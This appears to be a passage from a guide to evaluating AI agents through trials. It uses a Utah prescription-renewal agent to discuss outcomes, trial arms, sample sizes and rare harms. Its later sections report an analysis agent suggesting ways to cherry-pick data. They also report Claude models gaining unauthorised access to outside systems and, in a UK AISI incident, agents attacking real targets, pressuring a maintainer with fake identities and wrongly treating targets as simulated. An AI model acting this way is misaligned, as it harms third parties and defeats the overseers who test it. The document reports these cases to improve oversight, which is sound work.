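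A better primary outcome is **the share of patients who have an unplanned hospital admission or die, from any cause, within 12 months of their first renewal request**. It captures both help and harm, since a missed blood pressure tablet and an unsafe blood thinner can each put someone in hospital. Because every cause counts, nobody has to judge whether the medicine was to blame. Hospital staff also decide on admissions without the agent, whereas the agent may advise people to go to the emergency department. Emergency visits would be more common and so easier to study, but they would partly measure the agent's caution, much as rearrests partly measure policing.

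The count should include everyone who makes a request, even if the agent passes it to a physician. Otherwise the agent could improve its results by handing the sickest patients to physicians. The data should come from hospital and death records, because patients who become seriously ill may stop using the app.

Most hospital admissions have nothing to do with a renewal, so any effect on admissions will be small and the trial will have to be large. The state could leave people who take only vitamins or hay fever tablets out of the main analysis, since a renewal is unlikely to keep them out of hospital. Adherence would be a secondary outcome that helps to explain the result. If adherence rises and admissions do not fall, the extra pills probably made little difference.

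A single primary outcome can hide a serious harm to a few people, so the state should also count specific harms:

| Harm | What to count | How the agent could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Bleeds that need hospital treatment, among patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel | It misses a warning sign or a new medicine |
| Outdated treatment | Renewals that independent physicians with the full record judge to be wrong | It does not know about a recent test result |
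| Gaps in treatment | Patients who go a week or more without their medicine after asking for it | It passes on a request that then waits in a queue |
| Missed check-ups | Patients on blood pressure drugs with no reading in 12 months | Patients no longer need to visit a clinic |
| Worsening depression | Suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions among patients on antidepressants | It accepts "fine" as an answer where a doctor might not |
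| Deception | Prescriptions that people get by manipulating the agent | It relies on what users type |

The state should count these in the comparison group too. People on blood thinners also bleed when doctors renew their prescriptions.

An average can hide opposite effects in different people. People with no regular doctor may gain the most from the agent, because without it they would often get no medicine at all, but they also have nobody else to notice a problem. The state should report results separately for people without a regular doctor, people over 65, people who take five or more medicines, and people who use the service in a language other than English. Wilder and Zhou warn that subgroup comparisons need a lot of data and are particularly prone to false positives, so the state should avoid adding many more groups, and evaluators should name the groups beforehand.

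Follow-up should last at least twelve months. The agent renews for up to 90 days at a time, so a patient might have only four renewals in a year, and a drug that slowly damages the kidneys may take more than a year to put someone in hospital. Rechecking the same hospital records after two years would cost little. Some harms, such as gaps in treatment, will show up within weeks, and the state should check for those early.

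The service also affects people who never use it. If doctors spend less time on renewals, other patients may get appointments sooner. But doctors still have to handle the requests that the agent passes on, including some it didn't need to, and pharmacists may have to phone someone about a doubtful prescription. The state should therefore record waiting times at nearby clinics and the total time that doctors and pharmacists spend per 100 requests, including time spent reviewing the agent.

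### Why the choice has to come before the data

With this many measures, some may look good by luck. If an agent has no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant benefit is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). An evaluator who chooses the primary outcome afterwards can report only that one. The chance is somewhat lower if the outcomes are related, and higher if the evaluator also tests extra subgroups and time periods.

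The HeRO trial in premature babies was a good study, but its result on deaths is less certain than it would have been if the researchers had made deaths the primary outcome at the start. The fall in deaths was statistically significant. The primary outcome was the number of days a baby spent alive and off a ventilator, which averaged 95.9 out of 120 with the display and 93.6 without, a difference that was not significant. Death is a more important outcome, and the researchers reported both results openly.

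AI can search for a favourable result in seconds, a task that once took an analyst hours. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse product experiments. Staff wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing data from unfavourable days.

An AI analyst's conclusions can also depend on how the data are described. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), a model called GLM-5.2 analysed medical data built to contain a harmful effect. It found the harm in 100% of runs when the exposure was labelled as alcohol, but in only 12% when it was labelled as a vaccine. Stating exactly which effect to estimate raised the vaccine figure to 28%, and explaining which variables came after the exposure raised it to 46%. A precise plan reduced the bias but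 left a large gap, so people would still need to check the analysis.

Utah should therefore publish its plan before anyone compares the agent's patients with others. The plan should specify the primary outcome, when and from which records the state will measure it, and how the analysis will account for patients who move away. Phase one can remain more flexible. Wilder and Zhou think a pilot should be free to adapt because its purpose is to find practical problems, provided nobody uses it to claim the system works. The state could use the physicians' reviews to learn which harms to look for, then finalize the list.

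A fixed list of outcomes will miss some effects, so the state should also record incidents that nobody predicted. It should require less evidence to act on signs of harm than on signs of benefit. A cluster of unexpected strokes is reason enough to pause and investigate, but a new study should confirm an unexpected fall in migraines before anyone uses it to justify expanding the service.

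## Trial designs for AI agents

To learn whether the Utah agent keeps patients out of hospital, the state would need a comparison group of patients whose prescriptions somebody else renews. It would have to decide what happens in each group, or "arm", of the trial and whether to randomize individual requests, physicians or whole clinics. Those decisions affect what conclusions the result can justify and how many patients the trial needs.

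### What each arm is for

A trial can compare people alone, people with the AI, and the AI alone. Each pairing answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI v people alone | Should staff get the system? | Physicians who see the agent's recommendation v physicians who don't |
| AI alone v people alone | Should the system take over the job? | The agent's renewals v physicians' renewals |
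| AI alone v people with AI | Is the human check worth keeping? | The agent's renewals with and without a physician's approval |

Researchers have often chosen a comparison that doesn't match the planned use. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, criticise early studies for making AI compete with clinicians when hospitals would probably use it as a second opinion. The clinicians also had to diagnose from an image, without the patient records they would normally have. Utah's agent, by contrast, is meant to work alone eventually, but so far a physician has approved every renewal.

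A three-arm trial would solve this by randomly assigning each request to a physician working without the agent, to the agent with a physician approving each renewal, or to the agent alone. The extra arm requires 50% more patients, but without it the state would have no direct evidence about the effects of ending advance checks, the riskiest step in its plan. Physicians could still review the agent-only renewals soon afterwards, as the agreement provides for phase two.

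The control arm of a trial should follow normal working practice. Genin and Grote describe a colonoscopy trial in which researchers gave the control group a fake system so that doctors wouldn't know whether they had AI help. The fake system distracted doctors by flagging bubbles and faeces as possible growths, which probably made the real AI look better than it was.

### Testing the AI alone without letting it decide

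Courts are unlikely to let an algorithm set bail as an experiment, but a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much researchers can learn without that. Soon after an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a promise to return or demands cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to recommend one or the other. The trial randomized, case by case, whether the judge saw the recommendation.

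*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis, found that the recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, with some signs that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men the formula rated as risky. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used interim data on 1,891 cases to test whether the recommendation improved decisions. The judge agreed with the formula in about 70% of cases without the recommendation and 75% with it, but did not make significantly fewer mistakes when shown it.

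Counting mistakes is difficult here. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible. If the judge demands bail from someone who would have behaved well anyway, nobody can see it. Random assignment gets around this because, on average, both arms contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. The judge either releases those people, which the records show, or demands needless bail from them. So, as a share of all cases:

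change in needless bail = −(change in well-behaved people released)

If the judge releases two more well-behaved people per 100 cases after seeing the recommendation, needless bail must have fallen by two per 100.

The researchers could also estimate how the formula would have done alone, because they had its recommendation for every case, even when the judge didn't see it. In 17–21% of cases, depending on the arm, the formula recommended bail but the judge released the person, so the researchers could see from the records what happened next. In another 7–9%, the formula recommended release but the judge demanded bail. The researchers couldn't know how release would have turned out in those cases, so they calculated a range from the best to the worst possibility. Even with that uncertainty, the formula alone would have demanded needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. A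 large language model also did worse than the judge, but the analysis is from 2024 and newer models may do better.

The interim data mainly illustrate the method. The judge may have learned how the formula worked and applied that knowledge in cases without a recommendation, which would hide some of the formula's effect. But the finding fits the wider evidence. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in courts and concluded that such tools have changed judges' pretrial rulings and sentences only slightly, if at all.

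Any organisation can copy the part of this design that made the agent-alone estimate possible by running the agent silently on real cases and recording what it would have done, without showing anyone the output. Utah could do this with renewal requests at ordinary clinics. A silent run shows how often the agent and physicians disagree, and about which drugs, without putting patients at risk from the agent's decisions. It can't show how patients would answer the agent's questions or whether they would take the pills, so it should come before a trial rather than replace one.

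### Cases, workers, offices or weeks

The simplest design randomises individual cases, and it usually needs the fewest cases. It works only if there is no spillover, meaning that the treatment of one case doesn't affect another.

Suppose the hospital from earlier sections tosses a coin to assign each patient to the booking agent or the clerks, and the agent phones its patients faster than the clerks do. The agent's patients take the convenient slots and miss 9% of their appointments. The clerks' patients get what is left and miss 13%. The trial shows a benefit of four percentage points, but the agent has only moved the convenient slots from one group to the other. If the agent phoned everyone, the same number of people would get those slots, and perhaps 11% would miss their appointments, the same as if the clerks phoned everyone.

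Staff can also carry what they learn from an AI into cases where they don't have it. One solution is to randomise workers instead of cases. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) did this with 85 participants in a police department's patrol division to test Draft One, Axon's AI software for writing police reports. The trial found no meaningful time saving. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, had found that reports took eight minutes with the software and 23 without it, according to KQED, a public broadcaster. Axon advertised an 82% time saving there, a figure that Adams suspected came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. The software has probably changed since 2024, so the trial is weak evidence about current products, but it does show how far a department's own figures can be from a controlled comparison.

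Randomising workers can produce unbalanced arms when there are few of them. If a trial randomly splits three senior and three junior doctors into two arms of three, there is a one in ten chance that all the senior doctors will end up together, and the trial would then mostly compare senior doctors with junior ones. Genin and Grote therefore prefer to randomise each pairing of doctor and patient, so that every doctor works both with and without the AI. This is good advice if doctors learn little from the AI that they can use without it. Otherwise, randomising doctors is safer, provided there are enough of them.

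### Two trials in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of almost 40,000 visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics a tool called AI Consult, which used the language model GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it. During the study, the share of visits in the AI group that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes. Such learning is a reason to keep each clinician in one group, because a clinician who switched would have taken those lessons along.

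Independent physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When Penda phoned patients about a week after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant.

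Penda also ran the tool silently for the control group. At first, clinicians who could see the red alerts left the problem unresolved only slightly less often than clinicians who couldn't. Managers responded by coaching the AI group and showing its members how they ranked against their colleagues, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. The reviewers also judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may improve the records more than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

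*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI arm and 2.0% in the control arm. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

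The raw figures slightly favour the control arm, while the adjusted ones favour the AI, because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI arm and 24 to the control arm, while another contributed 90 and 585. Some clinics presumably have sicker patients, so the raw difference between the arms partly reflects differences between clinics. Reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better. The trial does not establish whether patients benefited slightly or not at all, but it found no sign that the tool had harmed them. Many clinicians in the control arm had probably used some version of the tool before, which could have made the arms more alike.

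### Offices and time periods

Sometimes even workers are too closely connected to separate. Colleagues share a queue, or one of them passes on what the AI suggested. Evaluators can then randomise whole offices, in what they call a cluster trial. (The trials at Penda were also cluster trials, with each clinician's patients as a cluster.)

An organisation that plans to give every office the agent can use a stepped-wedge trial, in which all the offices start without the agent and then get it in random order.

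| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | Staff | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Office B | Staff | Staff | Agent | Agent |
| Office C | Staff | Staff | Staff | Agent |

In months 2 and 3, some offices have the agent and others don't, so the evaluator can compare them under the same conditions. The design suits public bodies because they often deploy in stages anyway and lose almost nothing by choosing the order at random. But the agent handles more of the work as time passes, so the evaluator has to separate its effect from anything else that changes over those months, which would take far more than three offices. Changing the model halfway through would make the result hard to interpret.

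An evaluator with only one office can randomly assign each week to the agent or to staff. This would avoid much of the spillover in the hospital's booking trial if appointments booked in one week didn't compete with those booked in the next. It would work badly for Penda's tool, because in the weeks without it clinicians would still remember what they had learned from it. It would also work badly for any outcome that takes months to appear.

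### Better than staff, or no worse

A superiority trial tests whether the agent is better than the comparator. Utah should run one if it claims that the agent keeps patients out of hospital. If it claims only that renewals become quicker and cheaper without becoming more dangerous, a non-inferiority trial is enough. Before the trial, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest increase in harm that would be acceptable in return for the other advantages. The agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in harm lies below that margin.

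This is much harder than finding "no significant difference", which a small trial will usually do. Suppose physicians and the agent each handle 250 renewals, and both make serious errors in about 1% of them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −1.7 to +1.7 percentage points. The supplier could truthfully report no significant difference even if the agent's true rate of serious errors were almost three times the physicians' rate.

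The best large example of a non-inferiority trial in medical AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas. The primary outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The researchers would accept an increase of up to 20% in the rate of these cancers.

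There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (about 82 women against 93), a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI-supported service passed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with no more false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

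This is strong evidence for the service the researchers tested. The margin was strict in absolute terms, allowing about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and interval cancer rates reflect patients' health much more directly than agreement with a radiologist would. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't support removing radiologists entirely.

Unlike in a superiority trial, running a non-inferiority trial sloppily can help the agent pass. If staff secretly use the agent in the control arm, or physicians take over half the agent's cases, the arms become more alike and the difference between their results shrinks. Evaluators should therefore require the agent to pass both an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, and a per-protocol analysis, which counts only those who received what the plan specified.

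Intention-to-treat analysis also matters because it includes patients whose data the AI cannot use. Genin and Grote describe an eye-screening system, tested by Google in Thailand, that rejected more than a fifth of photographs as too poor to read. The clinics asked those patients to come back another day. Leaving such patients out of a trial's results could make the AI look better, since the rejected photographs would come disproportionately from badly equipped clinics.

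### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose physicians make a serious error in 1% of renewals, as judged by independent reviewers with the full medical record. Utah will accept the agent if its rate is less than half a percentage point higher. The state wants only a 2.5% chance of passing an agent that is exactly half a point worse, and an 80% chance of passing one that is as good as the physicians. Statisticians call the 80% the trial's power. The formula is:

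cases per arm = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

Here *p* is the error rate. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 2.5% and the 80%. So the trial needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 6,200 cases per arm

That assumes nobody stops the trial early. Utah's first two phases cover 1,250 patients and have no control arm. If reviewing a case takes ten minutes, the 12,400 cases would take about 2,070 hours, or roughly a year's work for one physician. That is a substantial expense for a start-up but a small one for a service that might eventually handle renewals for a whole state.

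A supplier could make the trial much cheaper by asking for a wider margin.

| Margin (percentage points) | Highest error rate it tolerates | Cases per arm | Chance that an agent with a 1.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 24,900 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 6,200 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 1,550 | 24% |

An agent with a 1.5% error rate makes 50% more serious errors than the physicians, yet with a one-point margin it has about a one in four chance of passing. A larger trial can't correct a margin that is too generous. With 6,200 cases per arm, the agent's chance of passing rises to about 71%, because the trial can show more reliably that the agent is less than one point worse.

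Even a margin of half a percentage point is generous by the standard of the Swedish mammography trial, because it allows a 50% increase in serious errors, while the trial allowed 20% more interval cancers. A 20% margin on a 1% error rate is 0.2 percentage points, which would require about 38,900 cases per arm. The organisation running the trial should state the margin as a number of people harmed. Half a point means up to 50 extra serious errors in every 10,000 renewals, and the state would have to explain what patients get in return. The organisation should also keep comparing later versions with the original physicians. If each version only has to be within half a point of the previous one, three upgrades could take the error rate from 1% to almost 2.5%.

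The previous section proposed unplanned hospital admission or death within 12 months as the primary outcome for Utah. This outcome is more common than a serious error but harder to influence. If 10% of patients are admitted or die, a trial with a one-percentage-point margin needs about 14,100 patients per arm.

Cluster trials need more cases still, because patients of the same clinic tend to be alike, so each extra one adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation measures how alike they are. It is 0 if two patients at the same clinic are no more similar than two patients at different clinics, and 1 if everyone at a clinic has the same outcome. Evaluators multiply the sample size by:

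1 + (cases per cluster − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

With 50 cases per clinic and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so each arm needs about 12,300 cases from 246 clinics instead of 6,200 cases. Collecting ten times as many cases at each clinic would reduce the number of clinics only to about 137 per arm, because the factor would rise to almost 11. Utah should therefore randomise individual requests if possible. It probably is, because patients apply one at a time through an app and one patient's renewal rarely affects another's.

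These formulas also help explain the uncertain result in Kenya. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients per arm, even without clustering. Agweyu and colleagues analysed about 4,700 per arm, with an average of 91 per clinician. If the correlation were 0.02, their 9,347 patients would have provided about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it was large enough to detect a dramatic one.

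### What the guidelines require

CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials in medicine, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for trials of AI. Researchers have to report, for example, which version of the system they tested, how staff used it, and when it failed or misled them. A related checklist, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before the trial. Genin and Grote point out that these checklists don't prescribe a method. A report could satisfy every item and still describe a trial with the wrong control arm.

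*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further, with 33 guidelines on designing trials as well as reporting them. Several would have prevented problems described above:

- Researchers register the plan publicly before the trial, with a single primary outcome, and state whether they are testing for superiority or non-inferiority.
- They keep the same version of the model throughout.
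- They randomise groups where people are likely to share the AI's output, and track who really used it.
- They change nothing between the arms except access to the AI. Penda's coaching of the AI group in the 2025 study would break this rule.
- They record harms in both arms in the same way, and set thresholds in advance for pausing the trial.
- They declare any support from the company whose product they are testing.

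The strictest guideline is to use a significance threshold of p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies in a new field can mislead many later ones. This would raise the sample in the Utah calculation from 6,200 to about 10,500 per arm. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per arm, so Utah could reasonably keep the smaller sample.

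According to the document, nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines produces better research. The guidelines were written for trials that give some people access to an AI and measure how well they perform, so some items, such as measuring participants' familiarity with AI, matter less when an agent works alone. Public bodies could still adopt the list above now, since most of it is long-standing good practice in medical trials.

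### When randomising is impossible

An organisation that can't randomise the service may still be able to randomise invitations to it. Utah lets patients choose whether to use the agent, so a plain comparison of users with non-users is unreliable. But the state could text a random half of eligible patients to tell them about it. Suppose 30% of invited patients then use the agent, compared with 10% of the others, and 9.8% of invited patients go into hospital, compared with 10.0%. The invitation changed what 20% of patients did, so the estimated effect on those patients is:

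(9.8 − 10.0) / (0.30 − 0.10) = −1 percentage point

Economists call the invitation an instrumental variable. The estimate is right only if the invitation affects health solely by getting patients to use the agent. If it also reminds them to phone their own doctor for a renewal, the estimate wrongly attributes the reminder's effect to the agent, so the uninvited half should receive a reminder that doesn't mention the agent. Because the invitation changes what only a fifth of patients do, the difference between the groups is a fifth as large, and the trial needs about 25 times as many patients as one in which everyone follows their assignment.

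Many agents pass a case to staff when their confidence falls below a cut-off, such as 80%. The evaluator can then compare cases just above and just below the cut-off, as with the £500 benefit claims described earlier. The result is weak evidence about the easy cases that the agent handles with 99% confidence, and the method fails if staff can adjust the score to keep certain cases for themselves.

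If the agent replaces staff everywhere in an organisation at once, the evaluator needs a comparison from outside it, such as the sister hospital in the earlier difference-in-differences example. When several such organisations are available, a synthetic control is usually better. This is a weighted average of the other hospitals, with the weights chosen to match the first hospital's record closely before the agent was deployed. A long and close match makes it more plausible that the two would have continued to match without the agent, but another change at the first hospital in the same month would still spoil the comparison.

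When evaluators have no other organisation to compare, Wilder and Zhou recommend at least projecting the earlier trend forward, a method called an interrupted time series. At the hospital, missed appointments fell from 12% to 9% in the six months after the clerks' last results. If they had already been falling by half a percentage point a month, that trend alone would have brought them to 9%, and the agent's estimated effect would be zero. Wilder and Zhou also ask evaluators to report whether the mix of people using the service changed when the system was introduced, because a hospital that started seeing healthier patients that autumn could show an improvement even if the agent had no effect.

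## Harms too rare for a trial to detect

The Utah trial in the previous section has about 6,200 renewals in each arm, which is enough to compare errors that physicians make in 1% of cases. It would be almost useless for comparing a harm that happens once in 10,000 renewals, such as a fatal bleed in a patient who should have stopped taking a blood thinner. At that rate, an arm of 6,200 renewals has a 54% chance of including no such deaths. If the agent caused these deaths twice as often as physicians, its arm would still have a 29% chance of including none. The state would need about 235,000 renewals per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

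### The rule of three

Evaluators can at least calculate how high a failure rate a clean record leaves open. Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance that *n* cases in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the evaluator looks for the rate at which its chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

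Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent cases without a failure. If the true rate were higher than that limit, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases would be less than one in 20.

Utah's first two phases cover 1,250 patients. If each made one request and none went seriously wrong, the limits would be:

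| Clean cases | Highest failure rate left open | Failures per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate could be far below the limit, but the state couldn't tell that from the count alone. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. At ten minutes per review, that is 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years' work for one physician. The state could manage that, but probably not the three million cases needed to show a rate below one in a million. Apart from any decision to pause the service, one failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, so the agent would need 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

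The limits are much worse for the riskiest drugs. If requests were spread evenly over the list, about 20 of the first 1,250 would involve apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. Twenty cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The rule also assumes that somebody would notice a failure. In phase three, physicians will review at most 10% of renewals, so 10,000 renewals will provide only 1,000 checked cases, and the limit will be 0.3% rather than 0.03%. Reports of harm may not reveal many more failures. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to report adverse health outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient with a serious bleed will go to a hospital, which has no obvious reason to tell Doctronic.

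### Hundreds of millions of miles

Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem with deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. There were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, so a fleet that drove this far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's own death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires data on about 96 deaths.

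The software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had described a more general limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Flight-control software should fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure to show this. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, and then sees it run for a while without failing, should give it only about a 50% chance of running that long again. After 1,250 clean renewals, then, the chance that the next 1,250 will all be clean is about 50%. To be 99% sure of the next 10,000, the state would need about 990,000 clean renewals. Fewer would be enough if the state already had good reason, from something other than the test, to expect a very low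 failure rate.

Self-driving fleets have since gathered a great deal of evidence. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have driven 271 million miles without a driver. By Waymo's count, they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports this as an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that the company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. An independent study by IIHS, a US road safety institute, covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06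 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

This is strong evidence about injuries, since the difference is far too large to be chance and an outside body also found a large reduction. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of RAND's test. In January 2025, however, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's car was not at fault, but the national rate counts every death regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

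Waymo got this evidence by putting cars on public roads, at first with a person at the wheel. Utah is starting in a similar way, with a physician approving every prescription renewal. But police and insurers usually hear about a serious crash, whereas the harm from a bad renewal may look like an ordinary illness.

### When a thousand cases count as fifty

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent. That is roughly true of renewals by many physicians, who have different habits and make different mistakes. But every copy of an AI agent has the same model and instructions, so an agent that misses a warning sign in one patient will probably miss the same sign in the next.

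The formula for cluster trials in the previous section gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the 1,250 renewals cover 50 kinds of situation, with 25 cases of each. One kind might be a patient on a blood pressure drug who has just started taking ibuprofen every day. The correlation in the formula measures how similar the agent's results are within each kind.

| Correlation | Independent cases that the 1,250 are worth | Upper limit on the failure rate |
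|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 0.1 | 368 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 96 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

Nobody has measured this correlation for the Utah agent. It is probably below 1, since language models can respond differently to almost identical descriptions, as Bean and colleagues found with the two users who described a brain haemorrhage. But even a modest correlation more than triples the limit.

Shared faults also change how harm is distributed. Suppose physicians make a certain serious error in one of every 1,000 prescription renewals. A trial of 10,000 renewals would include about ten such errors and would almost certainly detect some. Suppose instead that an agent makes the error only when an update to its list of drug interactions fails. The failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would affect every renewal. The average number of errors is again ten, but 999 times out of 1,000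 the trial would find none, and the other time all 10,000 patients would get a wrong decision. Because nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, one fault could also appear in several companies' products at once.

A shared fault can lie outside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and the same kind of mistake had connected the models to the internet when their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as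 serious. A deployer that finds nothing in one search of its logs should therefore be cautious about concluding that no incidents occurred.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

A clean test record is evidence about future use only if the agent behaves the same way in testing and in use. An incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives reason to doubt that agents do. While AISI was testing agents' hacking skills, some of them took harmful actions against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

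UK AISI's *Incident Report* found this kind of behaviour in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off safety filters that public versions normally have. It found no resulting harm. Of the 19 actions it identified, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, mostly from one sustained line of activity. Later agents also reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so separate runs were not fully independent.

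AISI then repeated the scenario in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's written reasoning often described its targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they recognised the tests or because their training had improved.

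We can't infer from the 10 in 122 figure how often deployed agents misbehave. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and a prescription agent can do far less than a hacking agent with open internet access. But the findings do weaken two kinds of evidence a deployer might rely on. An agent's answers about what it should do are a poor guide to what it will do, so Utah should test whether the agent refuses an unsafe renewal. And if an agent's stated reasons can be invalid, a physician who reviews a renewal needs to check the facts as well as the explanation.

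### Evidence that does not rely on waiting

A deployer can learn about rare harms without waiting for them to happen. In a hazard analysis, engineers and clinicians list the ways a system could hurt someone, work out what would have to go wrong for each, and decide what should prevent it. This can turn one very rare event into several common ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one patient in 100 has a new condition that makes their drug dangerous, that the agent misses it one time in 20, and that the pharmacist then misses it one time in ten:

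1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/20,000

The state could estimate each of these rates from a few thousand cases, whereas showing directly that the harm is this rare would take 60,000 cases without it. However, the pharmacist may see the same dispensing records as the agent and miss whatever it misses. The harm would then occur in one in 2,000 cases, ten times as often. A hazard analysis should therefore test whether the safeguards fail together.

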